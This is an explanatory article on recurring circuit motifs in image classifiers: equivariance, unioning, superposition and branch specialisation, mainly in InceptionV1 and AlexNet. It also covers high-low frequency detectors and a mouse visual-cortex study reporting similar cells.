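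f(g · x) = g · f(x)

For a family of rotated detectors, x is a patch of the image and f(x) is the list of the detectors' activities. The transformation g rotates the patch on the left side of the equation and moves each activity to the next detector in the list on the right side. Convolution guarantees an equation of this kind for shifts, because moving the image moves the pattern of activity with it. InceptionV1's architecture doesn't guarantee the equation for rotation, so it holds only approximately, as a result of training, and with some gaps in the families.

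Olah and colleagues found many such families. Line detectors repeat after a rotation of 180 degrees, and hatched-texture detectors repeat after 90. Other families vary in hue or size. Detectors for a contrast between two opposite hues vary in both hue and orientation, and rotating one by 180 degrees gives the same detector as swapping its hues. In the middle layers, rotated copies become less common, and mirrored pairs, such as detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog snouts, become more common. Olah and colleagues also include looser cases that don't correspond to any simple transformation of the image, such as long-snouted and short-snouted versions of a dog-head detector.

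The weights between layers follow one of three patterns, depending on whether the features in the earlier layer, the later layer or both have an orientation. A feature with no orientation is invariant, meaning that rotating the input does not change its activity.

InceptionV1 uses the invariant-to-equivariant motif to detect boundaries between colour and black-and-white. It builds each detector from two features that have no orientation, one for each side of the boundary. The pattern of weights rotates from one detector to the next, giving each its own orientation. High-low frequency detectors get their orientation the same way.

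*Equivariant to invariant.* The network then combines some of these boundary detectors into neurons that detect a black-and-white centre surrounded by colour, or the reverse. This pattern looks the same however it is rotated, so each neuron takes input from boundary detectors of every orientation, each at the matching place around the centre. The weight patterns are again rotated copies of one another, but here each copy belongs to a different input to the same neuron.

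In an equivariant-to-equivariant circuit, the detectors in both layers have orientations, and the weight between two detectors depends on the angle between them. Suppose four early curve detectors feed four later ones, and each connection is a single number. The weight is 2 if the two detectors have the same orientation, −1 if they have opposite orientations and 0 if they are a quarter turn apart.

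| Later detector | Early 0° | Early 90° | Early 180° | Early 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 90° | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 180° | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 270° | 0 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

Each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last number wrapping round to the front, so one row determines all sixteen weights. If only the early 0° detector fires, with activity 1, the later totals are 2, 0, −1 and 0, which the ReLU turns into 2, 0, 0 and 0. After a quarter turn of the image, the early 90° detector fires instead and the later activities become 0, 2, 0 and 0. The response has moved by one detector, as the equation requires.

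The general rule is W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b)), where a and b are the two neurons and T rotates both by the same amount. With ten orientations of each neuron, the rule leaves only 10 of the 100 connections independent. In InceptionV1, each connection is a grid of weights, which must also be rotated. If the earlier feature has no orientation, the later neurons differ only in the rotation of their grids, and without it they would all detect the same thing.

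Olah and colleagues spent a lot of time finding the families by hand. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, automated the search in layer 3b of InceptionV1. A group crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that receives the layer's activity for one image and must reconstruct its activity for 32 versions of that image, at 16 rotations with and without mirroring. Each feature has 32 blocks of numbers, one per version. Gorton shifted the blocks of one feature to find the best match with another, then grouped the features that matched. The groups largely agreed with the families already found by hand, and they were more distinct than those from an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Curve features matched themselves only after a full turn, while a line feature also matched itself after half a turn.

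A match in this test means that two features respond to rotated versions of the same thing. It doesn't show that the weights that compute them are rotated copies of each other. Gorton also studied only one layer of one network.

### Unioning over cases

ImageNet includes about a hundred breeds of dog, and many neurons in InceptionV1 help tell them apart. Some of these neurons form a circuit for dog heads that spans four layers. Over three of these layers, the network has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. At each step, each pathway excites its own next stage and inhibits the other's. The last step unions the two cases, with both pathways exciting a neuron that responds to heads facing either way.

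A small example shows what the inhibition adds. Let L and R be the evidence for a head facing left and a head facing right:

left = max(0, L − R)
right = max(0, R − L)
either = left + right

When L = 5 and R = 1, the image shows a clear head facing left, and the last neuron's activity is 4. When L = R = 3, the evidence is equally strong for both directions, as it might be for a jumble of eyes, fur and snouts, and the activity is 0. A neuron that added L and R would give 6 in both cases. Olah and colleagues compare the circuit to the logical operation XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The inhibition in InceptionV1 may not cancel the evidence as completely as it does in this example.

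The positions of the weights fit this account. Neurons that detect a head with a neck respond only when the head is on the correct side. In the last step, the two regions of excitation extend from the centre in different directions, so the snouts of left-facing and right-facing heads can meet at the same point. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training found this solution, because the network could have detected the jumble of parts regardless of their position. It may do a little of that too, since some parts of the head also influence the later detectors directly, bypassing both pathways. The researchers planned to test their account by editing the weights, but Distill's series on circuits has no article on the dog-head circuit.

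The circuit also contains equivariance, since the detectors for left-facing and right-facing heads are mirrored versions of each other. The inhibition between them is a two-by-two version of the weight table above. The last step goes from these equivariant features to an invariant one. Unioning is the broader pattern, because the cases it joins need not be mirrored or rotated versions of each other.

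### Superposition

The neuron that detects cars from their windows and wheels is in layer mixed4c of InceptionV1. The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. This mixing can't be due to a failure to tell cars from dogs, since the network already had a clean car neuron. Olah and colleagues believe that the mixing saves neurons.

Suppose three neurons, A, B and C, each detect a different kind of dog with activity 1, and a car activates all three at once. A later layer can recover both kinds of feature:

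car = max(0, A + B + C − 2)
dog A = max(0, A − B − C)

A car gives activities of 1, 1 and 1, so the car neuron's output is 1 and the dog neuron's is 0. A dog of the first kind gives 1, 0 and 0, so the outputs are reversed. The three neurons now represent four features. But if the car and the dog appear together, the activities add up to 2, 1 and 1. The car neuron's output is then 2, which is too high, and the dog neuron's is 0, so the later layer fails to detect the dog.

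The saving is therefore worthwhile only if cars and dogs rarely appear in the same patch. If each appeared independently in 1% of patches, they would coincide in one patch in 10,000. The network would make occasional mistakes but have a neuron free for something else. The saving can also be much larger than it is here. A layer of n neurons has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n.

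Superposition is an odd motif because it disappears when researchers treat features, rather than neurons, as the nodes of the circuit. A car detector neuron that connects to many dog detectors in the next layer becomes a car feature connected to the next layer's car feature. Superposition is perhaps better described as a way of storing features than as a pattern of connections between them.

### Why the patterns might recur

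Superposition should recur wherever a network has more useful features than neurons and the features are rarely active together. The usual explanation for equivariance is that the world is symmetric. A small piece of an edge can lie at any angle, so detectors for every angle are useful. Dogs face left about as often as right but are seldom upside down, which may be why mirrored pairs of detectors replace rotated copies in the middle layers.

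Alsallakh, Wroge and colleagues provide some evidence for this explanation in *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights* (2025). They averaged all the weight grids in a layer and measured how much the average changed under the seven rotations and reflections of a square. The symmetry came from training, since a network with random weights lacked it. It was strong in networks trained to classify photographs and weak in one trained to count heads. Adding mirrored copies of the training images increased it.

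Most layers of a network trained to read house numbers were highly symmetric, even though a 6 turned upside down is a 9. The average doesn't show whether a layer contains families, because it is symmetric both for a full set of rotated grids and for a set of grids that are each symmetric.

Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) proved in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* that if a network's overall function is equivariant, some set of weights computes the same function with every layer equivariant. If the network's own weights are identifiable, its layers are already equivariant. Weights are identifiable if any other weights that compute the same function differ from them only trivially, such as in the order of neurons within a layer.

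The idea behind the proof is easiest to see in a fully connected network whose output never changes when someone mirrors the image. Mirror every filter in its first layer and leave the rest alone. The new network does to an image what the old one did to its mirror image, so both compute the same function. Identifiability then implies that mirroring the filters can only have reordered them:

W₁M = P₁W₁

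Here W₁ is the table of first-layer weights, M mirrors the image and P₁ reorders the neurons. Every filter must therefore have a mirrored partner in the layer, unless it is its own mirror image. The same argument gives W₂P₁ = P₂W₂ for the second layer, and the curve table follows this rule for rotations.

The theorem relies on three assumptions:

- The equivariance must be exact, for every possible input.
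- The weights must be identifiable, apart from spare or duplicate neurons. Mathematicians have proved this for networks with certain activation functions, including the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), but for deep ReLU networks it remains an open problem.
- Changing the weights must be able to reproduce the effect of transforming the input, as mirroring the filters did in the example. A more general version of this condition covers convolutional networks with rotated images.

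An image classifier trained on ordinary photographs does not meet the first assumption. *SEIS* (2026) measured how the layers of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 images respond to rotation, scaling and similar changes. The equivariance score was about 0.95 in the early layers, but the invariance score reached only about 0.34 in the deepest layers, where a classifier that ignored such changes should be close to invariant. InceptionV1 also uses ReLUs, and the theorem does not cover the skip connections in ResNets, which carry a signal past one or more layers.

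ReLUs are a problem because two neurons with opposite weights can together pass a signal on unchanged: max(0, x) − max(0, −x) = x. The layer can therefore be equivariant without any reordering of its neurons. Shahverdi and colleagues saw this effect in small networks trained on CIFAR-10 images. During the second half of training, they rewarded the networks for treating mirrored images consistently. With tanh, many first-layer filters were symmetric or had a mirrored partner, sometimes with the sign reversed. With GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that obeys the same identity, many filters had an exact negative instead, particularly in the network trained to reproduce its input.

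They also fitted a linear map that predicted a layer's response to a mirrored image from its response to the original. In the tanh classifier, the map's error for the first layer was 0.077 times the size of the response for left-right mirroring and 0.48 times for up-down mirroring, which training had not rewarded. With GELU, the errors were 0.19 and 0.56. Approximate symmetry in the whole network can thus produce approximate symmetry in its layers, at least when training explicitly rewards it.

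The theorem does not explain how training finds such weights, or determine whether a layer will contain families of copies or features that are each symmetric. It therefore can't explain the ten curve detectors, which formed in a network that nobody trained to treat rotated photographs alike.

### Counting motifs automatically

None of this shows how common the three patterns are compared with chance, which is a particular worry for unioning. If the signs of weights were random, any two neurons would both excite a quarter of the neurons in the next layer. The dog-head circuit is less likely to arise by chance, because each step needs two positive and two negative weights in the right places, which has a probability of 1 in 16. Two such steps followed by a union have a probability of about 1 in 1,000. But a layer of 500 neurons contains nearly 125,000 pairs, so someone who searched by sign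 alone would find many examples. The dog-head circuit is convincing because the neurons also detect mirrored versions of the same thing and the positions of the weights fit.

Automated searches have become much larger, but they look for other patterns. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging network motifs to improve artificial neural networks*, analysed 882,000 three-node motifs to find out how they affect a network's performance. *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks* (2026) counts all 16 possible three-node patterns in small networks with feedback connections, then uses the counts to predict how well each network computes. *GraDE* (2026) replaces counting with a trained model that estimates how typical a pattern is, which makes larger patterns practical to search for. It searches the wiring that engineers designed,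 whereas the motifs in *Zoom In* are in the weights that training produced.

Like the smaller counts before them, these methods do not take into account what the nodes represent. A neuron that detects dog heads facing either way can have the same diagram as a polysemantic neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts, since in both cases two detectors excite one neuron. Telling a union of related cases from a mixture of unrelated ones requires knowing what the inputs represent.

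The choice of baseline can be as difficult as the counting. Zambra and colleagues warned that some of the motifs in their small classifiers might come from the layered design itself and have no importance for processing information. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, compared connections in seven language models with an exact chance level. For each pair of components, Wang measured how well the directions one writes to the residual stream line up with the directions the other reads:

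C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where W is the writer's weight matrix, R is the reader's and the bars denote a matrix's overall size. If the two had a random orientation, C² would average 1/d, where d is the width of the stream. Before training, only 2–3% of pairs of attention heads were more than two standard deviations above this level, and as few were that far below it. After training, 70–89% were that far from it in one direction or the other.

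In GPT-2 small, nearly half of the pairs scored significantly above chance, so a comparison with chance does little to pick out special ones. To find the strongest connections, Wang compared each pair with other trained pairs of the same kind and distance apart, which left 1,051 of 28,512. A motif count would also require choosing between shuffled and trained weights as the baseline, since trained weights may differ from shuffled ones in nearly every respect. Wang's method scores single connections, so it does not detect any of the three motifs.

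*A Path Already Walked* (2026), a position paper without experiments, argues that researchers should state what their nodes and edges are and compare motifs with random graphs that have the same layer order and connection density. It lists an excess of motifs in transformers among the claims still to test. Attribution graphs could be a starting point because their nodes are features. *Circuit Tracing* builds them by replacing a language model's MLPs with a more interpretable component and tracing the steps of the computation on a chosen prompt. However, a graph for a single input is poorly suited to studying equivariance or unioning, because their separate cases usually become active on different inputs. For vision models, researchers could start by counting the families that Gorton's method finds, then test how often shuffled weights produce equally regular tables.

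## High-low frequency detectors, in networks and in mouse visual cortex

High-low frequency detectors are neurons that respond to a fine pattern on one side of their patch of the image and a coarse pattern on the other. The spatial frequency of a pattern is how often it repeats over a given distance. Fur and dense stripes have a high frequency, while smooth or blurred areas have a low one. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) identified fifteen of these neurons in mixed3a, the layer of InceptionV1 just before the one containing the ten curve detectors.

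Neuroscientists knew of curve-selective cells in animals before anyone found curve detectors in InceptionV1, but nobody on the OpenAI team had expected high-low frequency detectors. This reduced the risk that preconceptions shaped what the team saw in other networks. The team also compared how several networks build these detectors, which it never did for curves.

### What the detectors respond to

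The team tested the neurons much as it had tested the curve detectors. The images a program generated to excite them always had a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, even when the program also rewarded variety. Among photographs, the neurons often responded most to a textured object in front of a blurred background, such as the lattice of a microphone or the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head. But they also responded to the text of a watermark and to the brushed metal of an MP3 player next to its shiny screen, so a change of frequency is enough to excite them even where no object ends.

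The team then drew patterns with a different frequency on each side of a dividing line, varying the line's angle and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each neuron responded most strongly to a limited range of angles, and together the neurons covered the full circle, so they form an equivariant family.

A change of frequency can help to locate the edge of an object. Cameras often focus on an object and blur what is behind it, and the two areas can differ in texture even if they are equally bright. Schubert and colleagues ranked neurons in the next layer, mixed3b, by the strength of their connections to the high-low frequency detectors. Eight of the top twenty help to detect boundaries. One of them, 3b:345, detects vertical boundaries by combining changes of frequency with edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines. It responds in much the same way whichever side has the finer pattern.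 The detectors also inhibit other neurons in places where an object should continue without a break.

### How InceptionV1 builds them

InceptionV1 builds these detectors mostly by the invariant-to-equivariant motif, arranging earlier neurons that have no orientation. Each detector's strongest inputs come from two groups of neurons in the previous layer, conv2d2, one responding to fine textures and the other to coarse textures. If fine textures on the left excite a detector and fine textures on the right inhibit it, coarse textures do the reverse. All the detectors use the same two groups and differ only in how they arrange them.

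To check that the groups were real, the team used non-negative matrix factorisation, a method that approximates a large table of numbers with a few simple patterns. Here the table contains the weight from every earlier neuron c to every detector n at every position d in its patch. With two patterns, the approximation is

W(c, n, d) ≈ h(c) · H(n, d) + l(c) · L(n, d)

h(c) measures how strongly neuron c belongs to one group, and H(n, d) is the layout that detector n uses for that whole group. l(c) and L(n, d) are the equivalents for the other group. An algorithm adjusts all four sets of numbers to make the approximation as close as it can, without any labels for which neurons respond to fine textures.

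"Non-negative" means that h(c) and l(c) can't fall below zero. A neuron can belong to a group to some degree or not at all, but it can't count against the group, so each group is a sum of neurons that a person can inspect. The layouts H and L can be negative because a detector has to inhibit as well as excite. Schubert and colleagues call this a one-sided factorisation because only h(c) and l(c) are constrained.

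The two layouts turned out to be nearly exact opposites. If F is the activity of the fine-texture group and C that of the coarse-texture group, a detector for fine texture on the left computes roughly

max(0, F_left − C_left + C_right − F_right)

Suppose each group has an activity of 1 where its texture is present and 0 elsewhere. Fine texture on the left and coarse texture on the right give 1 + 1 = 2. The reverse gives −2, which the ReLU turns into 0. If the same fine texture covers the whole patch, the total is 1 − 1 = 0, however strong the texture is. The detector therefore responds only when the texture differs between the two sides.

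The team also tested whether the groups respond to frequency in general, and not just to a few particular patterns, by showing the network single-frequency patterns at many angles. One group responded to high frequencies and the other to low ones, and the angle made little difference.

The two groups don't explain every weight. For instance, one earlier neuron detects contrasts of texture in a particular direction, but it contributes mainly as if it simply detected fine texture. InceptionV1's design may also make the groups look cleaner. Between 3a and 3b, the network compresses its features into fewer channels before arranging them in space, which is very close to what the factorisation does. The same groups would be more convincing in a network without this step.

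### The same construction in other networks

Schubert and colleagues found high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, and the detectors in each network covered every orientation. They also factorised the detectors' weights in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50. In each network, this gave two groups with nearly opposite layouts, one responding to fine texture and the other to coarse texture.

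| Network | Depth of the detectors shown | Two-group construction |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | about 33% | found |
| AlexNet | about 29% | found |
| ResNetV2-50 | about 29% | found |
| InceptionV4 | about 33% | not reported |
| InceptionV3 | not reported | found |

Depth here is the layer's number divided by the total number of layers. The match is less exact than the percentages suggest, because AlexNet has only eight layers, so neighbouring layers are more than ten percentage points apart. Some agreement is also to be expected, since a network must have texture detectors before it can compare textures.

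This is better evidence for universality than the original observations of curve detectors. The team compared both the features in one pair of layers and the weights between those features, as *Zoom In* had recommended. Some of the networks also lack InceptionV1's compression step, so that step can't be the only reason the two groups exist.

However, the team identified the groups in the other networks from generated images, and reported tests with drawn patterns only for InceptionV1. A factorisation set to produce two groups will always produce two, so the evidence is what the groups respond to. The team did not check how often other neurons in the same layers give equally tidy results, which would help in judging that evidence.

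AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50 are all convolutional networks for classifying photographs, and InceptionV3 is a direct successor of InceptionV1. Schubert and colleagues therefore overstate the differences when they call them "completely different networks". The evidence from other training data is even more limited, consisting of three candidate detectors in a version of AlexNet trained on photographs of places.

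### A prediction about brains

A brain differs from InceptionV1 far more than AlexNet does. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues suggested that artificial networks might predict features that biologists had not yet found in animals, and wrote that a successful prediction would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality. They mentioned high-low frequency detectors as a candidate because some neuroscientists had suggested them.

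Six years later, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, reported cells in mouse V1 that resemble these detectors. They used an inception loop, a procedure in which they recorded real neurons, trained a network to predict the neurons' responses, used that network to design new images, and showed the images to the same neurons.

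On the first day, awake mice with their heads held still saw 5,100 photographs from ImageNet, each for half a second. A microscope recorded the activity of thousands of neurons through a protein that glows when a neuron is active. Overnight, the researchers trained four copies of a convolutional network on these recordings. All the recorded neurons shared the network's three convolutional layers, and each neuron had its own final step. Other parts of the network corrected for eye movements, pupil size and running. On photographs not used in training, the median correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.71 across 33,714 neurons from 14 mice, after an adjustment for noise in the recordings.

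For each neuron they studied further, the researchers generated the image that should excite it most. They then looked for 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible but still produced a strong response. The program minimised

(1/20) Σᵢ max(0.85 − rᵢ/r_best, 0) − λ · min d(Iᵢ, Iⱼ)

where rᵢ is the predicted response to image Iᵢ, r_best is the predicted response to the best image, d is the difference between two images pixel by pixel, and λ sets how much variety counts. The first term penalises any image whose response is below 85% of the best. The second rewards the program for increasing the difference between the two most similar images. Whatever stays the same in all 20 images is what the neuron needs, and whatever varies is what it tolerates.

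Neuroscientists have long divided V1 cells into simple cells, which respond to stripes in an exact position, and complex cells, which respond to stripes of the right width and angle anywhere within the patch. Many of the mouse neurons fitted neither description. They needed a fixed pattern in one part of their patch, but in the other part they responded to many different pieces of the same texture. Ding and colleagues call this "bipartite invariance" and call the two parts the fixed and variable subfields.

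### What happened in the mice

The next day, the researchers showed the images to the mice. Averaged over 500 neurons in eight mice, the response to the 20 varied images was 75% of the response to the best image. The network had predicted 85%, the minimum the researchers had set, so it somewhat overestimated the response. The researchers had picked these neurons for the variety of their images, but randomly chosen neurons later gave similar results.

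To test whether the varied images worked only because they resembled the best image, the researchers made control images that were closer to the best image, pixel by pixel, than any of the varied ones. In the mice, random alterations of the best image produced only 55% of the response to the varied images, and pieces of photographs produced 63%. The neurons therefore tolerate particular kinds of change, not just any small change.

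Another test, in living animals, showed that the neurons treat the two parts differently. The researchers built new images by combining the fixed part of the best image with random pieces of a texture designed for the variable part. These images produced 86% of the response to the original varied images. When the texture filled the whole patch, the figure fell to 31%.

The evidence about frequency comes from the predictive network. Of 1,200 randomly chosen neurons, 76.5% preferred a higher frequency in the variable part than in the fixed part, and about 5% preferred the opposite. When pieces of photographs were placed in one part or the other, finer detail tended to strengthen the predicted response in the variable part and weaken it in the fixed part. Both effects were consistent but weak, with median correlations of 0.09 and −0.14.

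They then took the outlines of birds from a collection of photographs and filled each bird and its background with stripes. In a quarter of the images the stripes were the same everywhere. In the others, the bird and the background differed in frequency, in angle or in both. For 99.1% of the neurons, the image with the highest predicted response had a boundary. Three-quarters of the images had one, so this would often be true of a neuron with no preference too. Simulated simple cells are a more telling comparison, and 83% of them preferred the images without a boundary. For over three-quarters of the mouse neurons, the preferred image had a difference in frequency, though only half of the images had one.

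Andreas Tolias, one of the study's authors, said in a University of Göttingen press release that classic simple and complex cells respond to edges in brightness, whereas these neurons respond to differences in texture or spatial frequency. The paper reports that the mouse cells closely parallel the detectors described by Schubert and colleagues, and suggests that brains and artificial networks may share this way of detecting boundaries.

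### Did the study set out to test the prediction?

It probably did not. *Inception loops reveal novel spatially-localized phase invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, 2022) was an early version of the work, presented at a conference. Its stated aim was to find out which changes to an image V1 neurons tolerate, and its summary doesn't mention spatial frequency. The abstract of a first preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (2023), describes boundaries defined by frequency but makes no comparison with artificial networks.

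Ding, Tran and colleagues make the comparison in a 2025 version of their preprint, and suggest in its abstract that "universal visual representations" govern both biological and artificial systems. By then their co-authors included Sophia Sanborn, whom Olah and colleagues had thanked in *Zoom In* for discussing links between their work and neuroscience. The published abstract no longer mentions artificial networks, and the comparison is now a short passage in the discussion.

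An advantage of this history is that researchers who are not looking for high-low frequency detectors are unlikely to design their experiment, even by accident, so that it finds them. But nobody had decided beforehand what would count as a match. Interpretability researchers have described many features in networks, and neuroscientists have described many kinds of cell, so some pairs will look alike by chance. *Zoom In* had already named this particular feature in print, which limits this worry.

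Earlier work in psychology also makes the prediction less surprising. Ding and colleagues cite research from 1986 on how people use spatial frequency to separate objects from backgrounds, often seeing the area with finer detail as the object. A neuroscientist who knew this work could have looked for such cells without studying InceptionV1.

### Could the predictive network have produced the pattern?

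The researchers used a convolutional network to find a feature in mice that other convolutional networks are known to learn. They trained it from scratch on the mouse recordings, so none of its detectors came from an image classifier. But it learned from only a few thousand photographs, so its predictions for other images depend partly on what convolutional networks tend to learn. If such networks readily learn to compare textures, this one might have predicted that the mouse neurons do the same, even if they don't.

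Several checks make it less likely that the pattern is an artifact of the method. The researchers simulated simple and complex cells, trained the same kind of network to predict them, and generated images in the same way. The simulated cells showed almost no difference in preferred frequency between the two parts. The method therefore doesn't impose the pattern on every cell, although it might still distort the results for more complicated cells. Networks with different starting values or a different architecture also gave similar images for the mouse neurons.

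That different architecture is weaker evidence than it sounds. It came from a public competition to predict activity in mouse V1. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* uses the competition's model for other mouse recordings and describes that model as convolutional too.

The mice's responses protect best against this kind of error, but they support the two-part structure better than the preference for different frequencies. Schubert and colleagues drew patterns with a different frequency on each side and rotated them step by step. A fairly easy direct test would be to show mice the same patterns and record their responses, with no predictive network in between.

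### How closely the cells match

The mouse cells and the artificial detectors both divide their patch in two, and both tend to prefer a finer pattern on one side. But the artificial detectors respond to fine and coarse textures in general, and their two sides have nearly opposite weights. A mouse cell needs a particular pattern in a particular place on one side, while the texture on the other side can shift as long as it suits the cell. When Ding and colleagues replaced that texture with one designed for another neuron, the response fell to 74%. The variable side also seems to matter more, since removing it from the best image left only 33% of the response, while removing the fixed side left 74%.

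The proportion of cells also differs. InceptionV1 has fifteen high-low frequency detectors among many other kinds of neuron in the same layer. In mice, about three-quarters of the neurons sampled had the frequency preference, and the degree of two-part structure varied continuously from cell to cell. This looks more like a general tendency of mouse V1 than a separate family of detectors. The paper's comparison also does not cover whether the mouse cells form a family with a member for every orientation.

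The patterns are also much coarser than what people would call fine. In the test with striped birds, the "high" frequencies had stripes that repeated every 6 to 16 degrees of the mouse's view, while a thumb at arm's length covers about 2 degrees of a person's view. The resemblance is in the contrast between the two sides, not the absolute size of the detail.

Nobody yet knows whether mice build these cells from separate groups of fine-texture and coarse-texture neurons. Ding and colleagues examined wiring using a data set that combines recordings from a mouse's visual cortex with a map of its connections. Their analysis covered 19 sending neurons and 706 connected pairs. The receiving neurons tended to tolerate more variation than the sending neurons. That fits the idea that the cortex builds tolerant cells from less tolerant ones, but it doesn't show which neurons supply the two parts of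 a bipartite cell. The researchers hope to examine this once the map includes several inputs to the same cell.

So mice and networks share at most a feature, and the evidence for a shared circuit comes only from artificial networks. Even a partial match in mice is informative, because their visual system did not develop by learning to label photographs. If high-low frequency detectors existed only because of camera blur, we would have little reason to expect anything similar in mice. A more general cause, such as differences in texture between objects and their surroundings, would explain both.

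### What other species would add

Ding and colleagues want to know whether their findings hold in other species, such as monkeys, whose V1 is organised somewhat differently. The method is already available, as *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* uses predictive networks to compare neurons in macaques and mice, though for a different property. If macaques had cells with the same preference for different frequencies, the result would be harder to dismiss as a peculiarity of mouse vision.

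However, mice and macaques inherited much of their visual system from a common ancestor, so they could share a type of cell without having evolved it separately. They are therefore not independent cases in the way that two separately trained networks are. An octopus would be a more independent test, because its camera-like eyes evolved separately from those of mammals.

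## Branch specialisation

In branch specialisation, features of one type gather in one branch of a network. This is a larger-scale pattern than a family of detectors. Branches are sequences of layers that run in parallel and exchange no information until they rejoin. In a layer without branches, a feature is equally likely to occupy any neuron. If features are divided among branches in the same way across separately trained networks, universality extends to the overall layout of a network.

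### The two halves of AlexNet

The earliest known example is the network now called AlexNet. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained it on two graphics cards because it was too large for the 3 gigabytes of memory on one. They put half of each convolutional layer's filters on each card and let the cards exchange data only at certain layers. The first layer had 96 filters, 48 on each card. Filters in the second layer received input only from the 48 on their own card, while filters in the third layer received input from both cards. The first two layers therefore formed two branches.

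The two branches had the same number and size of filters and received the same images. After training, the first layer of one branch consisted mainly of black-and-white Gabor filters, while the first layer of the other consisted mainly of detectors for broad patches of colour. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues used feature visualisation to show that the division continues in the second layer.

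Voss and colleagues also report that the same split appears whenever AlexNet is retrained, when other architectures have their first few layers divided in two, and when those models are trained on Places photographs instead of ImageNet. AlexNet's two branches are interchangeable, so either one can end up specialising in colour. The evidence would be stronger if they had reported how many networks they trained and how clean the split was in each.

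AlexNet's fourth and fifth layers are split too, but specialisation there is hard to see. Voss and colleagues describe dozens of small clusters of neurons, each assigned to one branch, but say they can't be confident that the clusters are more than noise. Specialisation is clearer where a branch makes up a small part of its layer, because the branch can be devoted to a few of the layer's features.

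### How unlikely is the clustering in InceptionV1?

InceptionV1 has nine blocks, each with four branches. The branch with five-by-five filters is often the most specialised. In the layer mixed3a, it holds 32 of the 256 neurons, including all nine that detect a contrast between black-and-white and colour. In mixed3b, it holds 96 of the 480 neurons, including all 30 related to curves. These 30 include the ten curve detectors as well as neurons for double curves, circles, spirals and S-shapes.

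Suppose that training scattered the nine contrast detectors over mixed3a at random. The first would land in the five-by-five branch with probability 32/256. If it did, 31 of the remaining 255 places would be in the branch, and so on:

P = (32/256) × (31/255) × … × (24/248) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁹

For the 30 curve-related neurons, the same reasoning gives

P = (96/480) × (95/479) × … × (67/451) ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻²³

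Voss and colleagues give the looser bounds of 1 in 10⁸ and 1 in 10²⁰.

The calculation assumes that the categories were fixed before anyone looked at the branches. A researcher who inspects a branch first and then names what it contains will always find a category that fits. But even with 1,000 candidate categories for each of the network's 36 branches, the chance of at least one coincidence as striking as the contrast detectors would be about 1 in 11,000. Borderline neurons are harder to allow for, because "curve-related" is loosely defined and knowing which branch a neuron is in may influence how someone classifies it.

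The other assumption is that each neuron's placement is independent of the others'. If training always kept the nine contrast detectors together, the whole group would land in the five-by-five branch about one time in eight. If the curve-related neurons formed five such groups, all five would land in their layer's five-by-five branch about once in 3,000 times. The tiny probabilities therefore rule out random scattering and show that features cluster, but they don't show that the same features would cluster in the same branch of another network, because both counts come from a single network.

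### Branches or filter size?

The 5×5 branches are the smallest in their blocks but have the largest filters, since the other branches use 3×3 or 1×1 filters. Perhaps curve features are concentrated there simply because larger filters detect curves better. If so, filter size, not branching, would explain the specialisation.

Voss and colleagues reply by comparing the two neighbouring layers. Mixed3a and mixed3b contain fairly similar features at the same scale, so if filter size alone determined what a branch learns, their five-by-five branches should contain similar features. Yet the branch in mixed3a has no curves, and the one in mixed3b has no colour detectors. This is a good argument against filter size as the only cause, though it could still be one of several. The problem doesn't arise in AlexNet, because its two branches have filters of the same size.

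*What Matters in Branch Specialization?* (2021), an anonymous workshop submission, separates the two influences more directly in a small experiment. It trains two-branch networks on artificial images of striped patches. One branch is convolutional, and the other is fully connected and has about a third as many parameters. The network must estimate the angle of the stripes, which should suit convolution, and the average colour, which should suit the fully connected branch.

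In all ten seeds, the convolutional branch handled the angle task and the fully connected branch handled colour. The average squared error on the angle task was 0.0074 with both branches on. Switching off the fully connected branch left it unchanged, while switching off the convolutional branch raised it to 0.3367, the same as with both branches off. Changing how much each task counted during training did not change which branch handled which task.

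The next networks had two identical convolutional branches and had to estimate angle and size. Across five seeds, the branches still specialised, but less completely. Removing the less important branch raised the angle error from 0.008 to 0.05, and removing the more important one raised it to 0.27. Branching alone can therefore produce specialisation, and a difference between the branches can determine which branch gets which task. Filter size probably has this kind of influence in InceptionV1.

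The training schedule also affected specialisation. When the tasks alternated after every pass through the data, each branch specialised in a different task, but when they alternated after every ten passes, both branches contributed to both tasks. These networks had two explicit tasks with separate outputs, whereas an image classifier has one task, and any division of it has to emerge during training. The experiment shows what can cause specialisation, but it is still unclear how far this applies to networks trained on photographs.

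### A feedback loop during training

Voss and colleagues suggest that specialisation grows through positive feedback. At the start of training, the early part of one branch may by chance respond slightly more to colour. Later neurons in that branch can then reduce the network's errors most easily by using colour. As they come to depend on it, training further improves the early colour detectors, which makes colour still more useful to the later neurons. The other branch drifts towards black-and-white edges in the same way.

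Voss and colleagues also explain the effect in terms of communication. If a network must be divided into pieces that can exchange little information, features that use the same components should go in the same piece. That would explain why the five-by-five branch of mixed3b has a disproportionate number of boundary, eye and fur detectors, many of which share some components with curves. Voss and colleagues offer the loop as an intuition, and didn't follow a network through training to observe it.

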